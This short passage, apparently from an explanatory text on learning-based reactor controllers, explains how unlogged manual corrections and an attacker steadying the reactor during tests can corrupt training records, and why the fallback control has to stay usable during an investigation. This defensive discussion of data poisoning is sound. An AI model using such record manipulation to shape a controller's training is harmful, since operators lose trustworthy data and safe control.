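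Human control can also corrupt the next set of training records. If an operator steadies the reactor by hand and the software does not log the corrections as commands, the reactor seems in the records to settle by itself. A controller trained on those records may add no correction, just as it might if an attacker had steadied the reactor during the tests.

The fallback has to work well enough to run throughout the investigation, and operators have to record every manual action. If the fallback wastes fuel or loses money each day, managers will be under pressure to restart the learning system before anyone has established that it is clean.
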